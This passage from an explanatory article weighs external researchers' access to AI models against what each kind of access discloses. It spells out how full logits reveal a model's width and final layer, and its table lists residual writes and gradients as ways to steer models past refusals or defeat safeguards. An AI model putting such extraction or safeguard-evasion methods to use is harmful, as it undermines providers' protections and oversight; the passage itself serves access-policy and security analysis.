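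Critics want more access, though mostly of other kinds. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that the scopes are narrow and that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI says it expects to deepen the arrangements. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as a senior alignment researcher, but their list of materials for judging a model's alignment includes checkpoints, reasoning and training environments, and leaves out activations and gradients.

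### What each kind of access discloses

Companies have reasons to hesitate before granting access, since even access to outputs carries risks. *Expanding External Access* cites Carlini and colleagues (2024), who showed that a model's outputs can reveal its width and final layer. This is possible because the logits for each token are z = W_U · h, where h has 4,096 entries in the illustrative model. Each list of 100,000 logits is therefore a weighted sum of the same 4,096 columns of W_U.

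With a width of 2, for example, every list of logits is a weighted sum of any two independent ones. If two of the lists are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), the third number in every list must be the sum of the first two. In the illustrative model, a user can collect the full logits for 5,000 varied tokens, about 1 GB, and count how many lists are independent. The count stops at 4,096, the model's width, though rounding blurs the cutoff.

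The same lists also determine W_U, but only up to an unknown change of coordinates. For any invertible matrix A,

W_U · h = (W_U · A) · (A⁻¹ · h)

so the user can't tell W_U from W_U · A. Reading h as well settles which it is. Log-probabilities disclose almost as much as logits, because subtracting one token's score from all the others removes the constant difference between the two. A provider can hide the width by returning scores only for a fixed list of tokens shorter than the width, such as 1,000. The count of independent lists then can't go above 1,000.

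| Access | What it can disclose | A safer form |
|---|---|---|
| Logits or log-probabilities | Width, and the final layer up to a change of coordinates | Scores for a short, fixed list of tokens |
| Residual reads | Width and number of layers, and sometimes another user's text | Probe scores, or averages over many texts |
| Residual writes | A way to steer the model past its refusals | Limits on who can write, and on which prompts |
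| Gradients | Help in finding prompts that defeat safeguards | One attribution score per site |
| Component hook points | Whole weight matrices | One score per head or block |
| Bulk export | Material for studying or imitating the model without oversight | Training on the provider's machines |
| Checkpoints | Details of the training process, and versions without safety training | Activations on fixed texts |

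In the safer forms, the researcher's experiment runs remotely on the provider's computers and only the result comes back. Tlaie and Farrell call full use of a model this way "de facto white-box" access, because evaluators can run arbitrary processes on the model without copying its parameters. Limiting the size of results makes the weights harder to copy, but it doesn't protect smaller pieces of information. At 312 kB per result, it would take about 83,000 requests to extract as many bytes as the illustrative model's weights, but a single head's output matrix takes up only about 524 kB, and the model's width is a single number. A provider therefore has to check what a result contains as well as how large it is.

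Assessors who work on site use the company's devices, so activations for billions of tokens never cross an outside network, and the company can see which data they copy. On-site work is therefore better suited to training sparse dictionaries or exploring a model without a fixed plan. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell called on-site evaluation preferable but not yet feasible, but by the end of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to it.

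Charnock and colleagues expect on-site evaluators to see more sensitive information than remote ones, sometimes by accident. To reduce this risk, they suggest supervision, separate workspaces, limits on what evaluators can take away, and a waiting period before they join a competitor. These measures suit a few vetted people, but a remote interface could serve hundreds of researchers, including those who want to repeat someone else's experiment. Repeating experiments from the on-site pilots is difficult, since Transluce, for example, may not publish any results about OpenAI's internal-only models.
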